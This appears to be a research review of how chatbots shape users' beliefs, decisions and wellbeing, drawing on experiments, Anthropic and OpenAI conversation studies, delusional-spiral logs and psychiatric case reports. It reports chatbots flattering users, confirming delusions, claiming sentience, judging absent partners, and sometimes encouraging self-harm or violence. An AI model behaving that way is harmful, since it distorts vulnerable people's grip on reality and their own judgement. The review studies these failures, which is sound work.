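The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, and its right answers raised it by about 46. A chatbot that was wrong about half of the time therefore raised the group's overall accuracy slightly, to roughly 51%.

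The effect on confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have little reason to look for a second opinion. People with access to the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that persisted even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

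### When it is reasonable to defer

Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Nobody can avoid both entirely. A person who relies on an adviser more accurate than they are will adopt some of its errors but still end up with better beliefs overall.

A model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes it possible to calculate when deference helps. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* on her own, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer with probability *R* if the AI is right and *F* if it is wrong. Rearranged, the model gives her final accuracy as

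*h* + (1 − *h*)*aR* − *h*(1 − *a*)*F*.

The second term is what she gains from good advice, and the third is what she loses to bad advice. Suppose she is right 60% of the time and switches in 80% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. Her accuracy rises to 84% if the AI is right 90% of the time, stays at 60% if the AI is as accurate as she is, and falls to 44% if the AI is right 40% of the time.

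Blind deference is therefore reasonable only if the AI is more accurate than the person on that kind of question, and people often can't tell whether it is. If people defer more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong (*R* > *F*), they can gain even from an AI no more accurate than they are. Shaw and Nave's experiments provide a rough test of this, although their figures also include cases in which people would have given the AI's answer anyway.

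| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

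People usually told right AI answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. They did much better when Shaw and Nave paid them 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This suggests that people can still check an AI's answers but often don't think it worth the effort. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and outside the laboratory people seldom find out so quickly that advice was bad. The time limit appeared to leave people unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the difference between the timed and untimed groups wasn't statistically significant.

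People can also get more out of an AI system by making up their own minds first. *Beyond AI advice* analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. If each of the three is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the procedure gives the right answer 78% of the time. Someone who sees the AI's answer and follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong stays at 70%. The benefit in practice would be smaller if people and AI systems tended to give the same wrong answers.

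None of this works for questions without a correct answer, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more confident that they had made the best choice for themselves on such questions, but there was no way to check whether they had. Deferring to an adviser on these questions is reasonable only if the adviser knows what the person values, and it leaves the person's own judgement out of the kind of decision that most depends on that judgement.

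### Writing with a slanted assistant

Writing assistants influence people less visibly, because their suggestions become part of the writer's own text. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's slant affected the opinions in the posts, and it also shifted the opinions the writers stated in a survey afterwards. In 2024, Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported a similar change in attitudes on societal issues after people used biased autocomplete.

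*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), reviewing earlier work, notes that paragraph-long suggestions from an AI assistant may influence opinions more than shorter ones. Assistants can also change how people describe their own lives. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Indian writers who used AI suggestions described their festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

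The shift in opinion has at least two plausible explanations. The suggestions may bring arguments to mind that the writer wouldn't have thought of, in which case this is ordinary persuasion. Or people may come to agree with a position because they have just written in favour of it. The survey came right after the writing task, so it can't show whether the new opinions lasted.

A general warning probably wouldn't help much. A writer can refuse any single suggestion, but the slant becomes visible only across many suggestions, and most people see only the ones they receive. The labels that Cheng and colleagues tested also give reason for doubt, since readers who believed an AI had written the advice were no less influenced by it. However, a label that only identifies the source is weaker than a warning about which way the assistant leans.

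### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

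The differences between these groups were small. People who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The largest of these effects was a coefficient of −0.11 for emotional dependence, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but also slightly less dependent. Dependence was already low after the first week, with an average score of 1.45.

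People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. This more alarming result is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it for company. The same uncertainty affects the comparison between voice and text, because voice users talked for longer and the analysis adjusted for time. If longer use harms people, that adjustment could make voice look better than it was.

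Loneliness fell slightly overall, but so did socialising. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. According to the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), all participants received $100 for completing the study, so their daily use isn't evidence that they felt unable to stop.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford and AISI varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector, which is a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten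 minutes every weekday, about either personal problems or politics.

At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. People never rated the friendlier versions as more helpful. Attachment grew, however, with users of the friendlier versions feeling sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and keener to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8). Both effects were strongest for a moderately friendly chatbot, and the team estimates that typical models released in 2025 are fairly close to that level. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations therefore collect those ratings when friendliness is most appealing.

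About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person will develop this pattern for every 23 who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal problems. The team did not diagnose addiction. They measured "wanting" by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good.

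In the trial, users of friendlier and colder versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or in loneliness and social connection. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made no difference to either outcome. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A non-randomised comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics had helped a little and talking about problems had done nothing.

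Flattery had similarly mixed effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. Participants who used a chatbot had 12 conversations about often unwise personal decisions, such as neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. But they spent just as much time with other people, felt just as well understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility.

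### Company, or less company

Trials that compare AI use with no AI use have had mixed results on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. They were significantly less lonely than a control group on four days out of seven, although loneliness also fell in the control group over the week. In a later trial, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

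In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a control, one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 websites. Most participants normally used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, and the two-week group saw others in person more often. Some said they had asked family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. But the break had no significant effect on mood, wider wellbeing or time spent working.

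An effect this small would be hard for any one person to notice, but it could matter across a population. If loneliness follows a bell curve and everyone's loneliness falls by 0.10 standard deviations, the share of people above the old cutoff for the loneliest 10% drops to about 8.4%.

These results may be biased, though, because participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the control group, and 14% of the two-week group dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. The results are compatible with those on companion chatbots, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening while the habit of asking a machine slowly reduces contact with other people.

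### From weeks to years

Trials that last a few weeks can show that an effect exists and whether it is growing or shrinking, but not how large it will become. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. At that rate, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale, so the increase has to slow or reverse. The appeal of the friendlier chatbots was already fading within the month.

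Some effects may grow with time. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had started using ChatGPT earlier, while how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. One explanation is that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines and replaces small exchanges with others. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, so early adopters may differ from later users in other ways.

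Studies that follow people for longer have had to give up random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later, when 439 responded, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the paper linked to less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but no correction can fully make up for losing 63% of a sample. People who withdraw from others for some other reason may also use companions more.

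A long trial would be difficult but possible. Researchers could randomly assign willing users to either a more sycophantic or a less sycophantic version of the same assistant for a year, and test from time to time how well they judge new problems on their own. No one would have to give up AI. A developer could run this trial far more easily than a university, because it already controls which version each user gets.

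## Studies of real chatbot conversations

In an experiment, researchers choose the subject, pay the participants and keep the stakes low. Records of ordinary chatbot use come from people who started talking for their own reasons, often about a real marriage or illness, and who may have continued for months. Researchers can use these records to study behaviour that no ethics board would let them provoke, and to estimate how common it is. But nobody assigned the users at random, so the records rarely show whether a chatbot caused what happened to someone.

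### One and a half million conversations with Claude

The largest study is the one in which Sharma and colleagues introduced situational disempowerment (holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't one's own, or acting against one's values). They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy they used Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and researchers see only the totals and summaries:

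1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, using written criteria.
3. The same model described what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone word for word.

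On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate conversation rated as severe would still count as a match. The first step also missed about one in 10 relevant conversations.

The ratings covered three kinds of distortion. The rates in the table come from a summary of the study by Anthropic.

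| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

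Action distortion is the most common kind at the lower levels and the rarest at the severe level. It is probably rare there partly because the team rated each conversation separately. Someone who asks a chatbot about her job on Monday and her divorce on Thursday may be letting it make most of the decisions in her life, but neither conversation alone would show that.

These are rates of *potential* disempowerment, and many of these users may not have been harmed. For example, a user who asks Claude to write to her sister may agree with every word of the message. The team therefore also looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted what they had done. It found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its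 advice, and people who still hold a false belief don't regret acting on it.

### Where the risk is concentrated

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health, about the same for society and culture, and close to zero for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

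The low overall rates therefore partly reflect how many people use Claude for programming. A chatbot whose users talk more about their private lives could have higher rates even if it gave the same answers. ChatGPT may be an example. About 15% of its conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people, according to an internal OpenAI document described in Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of Claude conversations asked for such advice, though the two companies may define it differently.

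Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely:

- Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.
- Attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, was severe in 1 in 1,200.
- Reliance, meaning that the user seemed unable to get through the day without Claude, was severe in 1 in 2,500.
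- Authority projection, such as calling Claude "Master" and asking its permission, was severe in 1 in 3,900.

The stronger a factor was, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential and the user seemed to have acted on it. But the same model rated the factors and the distortions from the same transcript, so it may have rated dramatic conversations highly on both. Most conversations with severely vulnerable people seem to have gone reasonably well. Severe vulnerability was more than four times as common as severe reality distortion, so at least three-quarters of these conversations must have been free of such distortion.

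### What people asked for

In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was following or watching them. They described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch or a colleague's remark, and Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more, the suspicions grew into conspiracy theories involving relatives, employers and intelligence agencies.

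In another group, users asked Claude to judge their partners. Claude had heard only one side of the story but called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In a third group, Claude wrote users' romantic messages for them, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users sent these messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. Some people who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

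When Claude distorted reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by making things up. The next most common fault was false precision, meaning exact answers to questions that nobody can answer, most often about what another person thought or felt. According to Infobae, OpenAI's staff found a similar fault in ChatGPT, which gave firm answers to questions such as whether a partner would love the user again. Since two companies found much the same weakness in different models, it is probably not specific to either one.

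Users nearly always asked for the responses they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom objected to them. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgement and that Claude went along with it. This danger differs from that of the advisers with hidden aims in the experiments. Reducing sycophancy would only partly remove it, because an honest chatbot can also make too many of someone's decisions.

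Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which used conversations from March and April 2026, found that Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic after the user had pushed back. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all conversations that sought guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The 9% is compatible with the much lower rates in the December study because only 6% of conversations sought guidance. Sycophantic guidance therefore appeared in about 1 in 185 of all conversations, which is close to the December rate for *moderate* reality distortion. How common the problem looks depends largely on how severe a case must be to count.

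### Good ratings for bad conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which shares the text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion and all topics.

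Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had written, probably because those signs often included regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

Preference training that rewarded whatever users liked would reward some of the worst conversations. Developers would also hear few complaints about false beliefs, because the people who hold them are satisfied. However, people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer.

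The team therefore tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training. It prepared 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share of its picks would have risen as the sets grew. Their share didn't change much in either direction. This supports only part of Steinhardt's argument about training that rewards approval. Users' raw ratings do favour disempowering answers, but a preference model trained to reward honesty as well as helpfulness doesn't have to follow those ratings. However, this one didn't make disempowering answers much rarer.

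### Is it getting worse?

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which may have been partly responsible, but the increase took several months, and a change of model should have had an immediate effect. Conversations also shifted toward personal subjects, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rates rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

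Better models could also have caused the increase by giving users fewer failures to complain about. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 disempowering ones and 400 complaints about basic failures, such as broken code. If a better model prevents 300 of those failures, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to about 7% even though the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed. Signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or advice also rose in the summer of 2025 but then fell again. The disempowering share of rated conversations did rise, but that is weak evidence that Claude was harming more of its users.

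### What a small percentage means among 1.2 billion people

OpenAI has counted people instead of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated three rates among the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
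- 0.15% show signs of a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated from these rates that 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal intent, and 1.2 million showed signs of heightened attachment. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same rates, the figures would be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. The three groups can't be added together, because some people belong to more than one.

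These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in every population, so any service with a billion users will have many who suffer from them. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT's users with similar people who don't use it.

The software that detects these signs also makes mistakes, which matter most when the signs are rare. Suppose that 0.03% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, the rate OpenAI reported, but two-thirds of those flags would be errors. The true number among 1.2 billion users would then be 360,000, not the 840,000 that the reported rate implies. The software could also undercount, since people who hint at suicide without naming it are easy to miss. OpenAI acknowledges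 that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases.

People still use these rates. In August, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the 0.15% rate for suicidal intent by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people. But the rates may have changed, as OpenAI warned they could. About a third of today's users have joined since October 2025. If they were half as likely to show suicidal intent as earlier users, the overall rate would be 0.125%, or 1.5 million people instead of 1.8 million.

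OpenAI has also retired GPT-4o, the model linked to many of the reported delusions, and both the company and outside researchers have found its newer models safer, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Safer answers could prevent some delusions from growing and discourage some attachments, but they would do less to reduce the number of people who are already in despair when they open the app.

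Anthropic's rates are harder to convert into numbers of people, because they are percentages of conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Suppose each user has 10 conversations a week. If the severe ones are spread evenly across users, about 0.8% of users will have at least one in any week. If they all come from a few people whose every conversation is severe, the share is only 0.076%. The published rates are therefore compatible with either a mild risk for many people or a serious risk for a few.

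### Inside delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied a few people in depth, the opposite of Anthropic's approach. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of whom belonged to a support group called the Human Line Project. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The team listed 28 features to look for, such as the chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them.

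More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Nine of the 19 developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and every one of them came to treat the chatbot as sentient. One began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that a character was alive.

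Affection and delusion often occurred together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message. The chatbot's declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer anyway.

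Two of the researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They rejected 51 of the 133 messages flagged as violent, which shows how unreliable automatic labels can be. In response to the 69 messages confirmed as suicidal, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested sources of help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. In response to the 82 messages confirmed as being about violence toward others, they discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably because the two figures were mixed up.)

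The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell which of these features are specific to delusional spirals. Chatbots may be just as flattering to heavy users who never become deluded. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their list describes what happened to these people and can't be used to identify delusional conversations in general.

Mehta and colleagues, who studied feedback loops in much the same messages, also estimated how quickly each influence faded. A user's effect on the chatbot halved in less than half a turn, while the chatbot's effect on the user took about 0.8 of a turn to halve, so the chatbot's effect became the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took two and a half turns to halve. That effect had multiplied the odds of a delusional statement by at least seven for about a quarter of the chatbots' messages.

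Flattery may therefore be only part of the problem. A chatbot also tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so one bad answer makes the next more likely. But bad answers could also follow one another because the conversation stayed on the same strange subject.

Anthropic uses this tendency to test new models. It takes real conversations in which an older Claude flattered the user and has the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. *DelusionEval* (2026) applies the same idea to delusions, using 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through a delusional spiral. The chatbots it tested still showed behaviours typical of these spirals, so newer models can fail once a conversation has gone wrong.

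### Who gets to see the records

Outside researchers have to rely on volunteers, as Moore's team did, or on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic released some unflattering results along with its rating criteria, so another company could repeat the study on its own chatbot. But one of Anthropic's models judged conversations with its other models, and nobody outside the company can check a sample. OpenAI's figures on life advice became public only because an employee gave the document to *The New York Times*. As Infobae points out, the figures don't show how many people ask for such advice or whether those people act on it.

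A company's summary of its data can also hide its heaviest users, who may include the people most at risk. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. If 98% of teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and 2% for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

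Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers secure access to anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases in which nothing bad happened. Researchers could use the borderline cases to look for differences between people who spiral and people who have similar conversations but come to no harm. Transcripts alone wouldn't show what people did after the chat, or whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people some time after Claude has advised them, which could at least show whether they still think the decision was their own.

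## Clinical reports and court cases

Psychiatrists who treat people with AI-associated delusions can find out whether a patient had been sleeping, taking drugs or already ill, which a chat transcript doesn't show. Some have published case reports. Lawsuits add the accounts of bereaved families and parts of chat logs that would otherwise have stayed private. Both kinds of source describe people who came to serious harm, so they are little help in estimating how often chatbots harm people.

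### A disputed label

Psychiatrists usually diagnose psychosis from at least one of four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, defines delusions as unusual, false and fixed ideas. He reserves the word for complete conviction, so someone who is 60% or even 99% sure that a chatbot is sending her secret messages doesn't quite have a delusion, because an argument might still change her mind.

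Most people with "AI psychosis" seem to have delusions and little else. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compared reported cases with the standard diagnostic manuals and found that hallucinations were rare and that the disjointed speech found in some psychotic illnesses wasn't prominent. Because of this pattern, James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, had already suggested "AI delusional disorder" as a better name in Robert Hart's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* (2025). *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, uses a name that doesn't claim a new disorder.

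Clinicians also object that the term "AI psychosis" suggests AI causes psychosis, which nobody has established. Existing diagnoses may already cover many cases, since doctors routinely record stress, drug use and other circumstances that contributed to an episode. People also use the label for mania (abnormally high mood and energy) without psychosis, and for intense attachment to a chatbot. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, complains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that any case involving AI now gets the label, which makes it harder to recognise the people for whom it may be accurate.

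The main argument for the label, made by Au Yeung and colleagues, is that it could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as the recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. They also see something new in these cases. People have long had delusions about technology, but a chatbot, unlike a television, can help someone elaborate a delusion.

### How the cases usually unfold

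According to Au Yeung and colleagues, most reported cases begin with everyday use. The conversation turns personal or philosophical, the user mentions an unusual idea, and the chatbot confirms it and adds to it. Sessions grow longer and cut into sleep, work and time with other people. Eventually the user acts on the belief. The most common beliefs are that the user has had a spiritual awakening or found a hidden truth, that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and that it returns the user's love.

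This sequence summarises press stories and case reports, and parts of it, including the growing use and the withdrawal from people, also reflect the team's clinical judgement. Journalists and doctors are more likely to write about dramatic cases, and nobody has counted the people who chat just as intensively and stay well.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares the feedback loop between user and chatbot to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The comparison isn't exact, because a chatbot gives up its position too easily when challenged. A sceptical friend could probably get it to stop supporting the delusion in a few messages, but the user has no reason to challenge it.

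Some users also let AI make decisions and moral judgements for them and run their day. People with schizophrenia sometimes feel that an outside force is controlling them against their will. These users instead welcome the AI's control, so they are unlikely to complain about losing their own.

The belief can lead to dangerous actions. Torous gives the example of a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin and encouraged his plan.

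### A woman with a psychiatric history

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took an antidepressant and a stimulant but had no history of psychosis or mania. She had a good technical understanding of language models.

She began using GPT-4o after a shift that left her 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It told her that it could never replace him and that nobody could download his whole consciousness, but it listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging.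 As she became surer that she could reach him, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped the stimulant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She returned to hospital for three days and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

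Doctors take a suspected side effect of a drug more seriously if it disappears when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it. Ms. A's illness followed this pattern with ChatGPT, but her sleep and stimulant use changed at the same times, and she had also stopped taking the antipsychotic before the relapse. By then her ChatGPT had been upgraded to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If she was right, the relapse didn't require an unusually compliant chatbot.

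### Two men without one

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He took a large amount of magic mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked to GPT-4o about what he believed was a spiritual awakening.

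When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed", and it suggested ways to promote his revelations. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked about mania, it treated his question as a sign that he was well, replying that manic people usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care.

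In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice, and doctors detained him under mental health law. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks in hospital, then spent six more weeks in a private unit, where he stopped taking the antipsychotic and still recovered.

Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution by the chatbot speculative. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment, because he cited its advice as a reason for refusing the medicine. Girgis suspects that "AI psychosis" most often takes a similar form, in which a chatbot persuades someone with an established illness to stop their medication and the symptoms return.

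A Danish student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, developed an illness that drugs can't explain. In early 2025 he gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep his thoughts from people who didn't understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave.

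His family took him to hospital, where he mentioned ChatGPT, but nobody followed up. The connection came to light about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. By then he had recovered without taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He and his psychiatrist both believe that ChatGPT helped cause the illness.

Of these cases, his is the strongest evidence that a chatbot played a causal role, but it isn't conclusive. He was finishing a thesis while close relatives were seriously ill, and a first episode of mania can occur at his age without any chatbot. He also kept using ChatGPT in hospital while his symptoms eased. He was still well seven months after discharge, but that is too soon to rule out bipolar disorder.

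Physical illness can also complicate these cases. Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at hospital with a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to investigate physical causes too.

### Cases in hospital records

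*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of AI psychosis in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words connected with AI, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes themselves. In 28 patients, or about one in 7,700, chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

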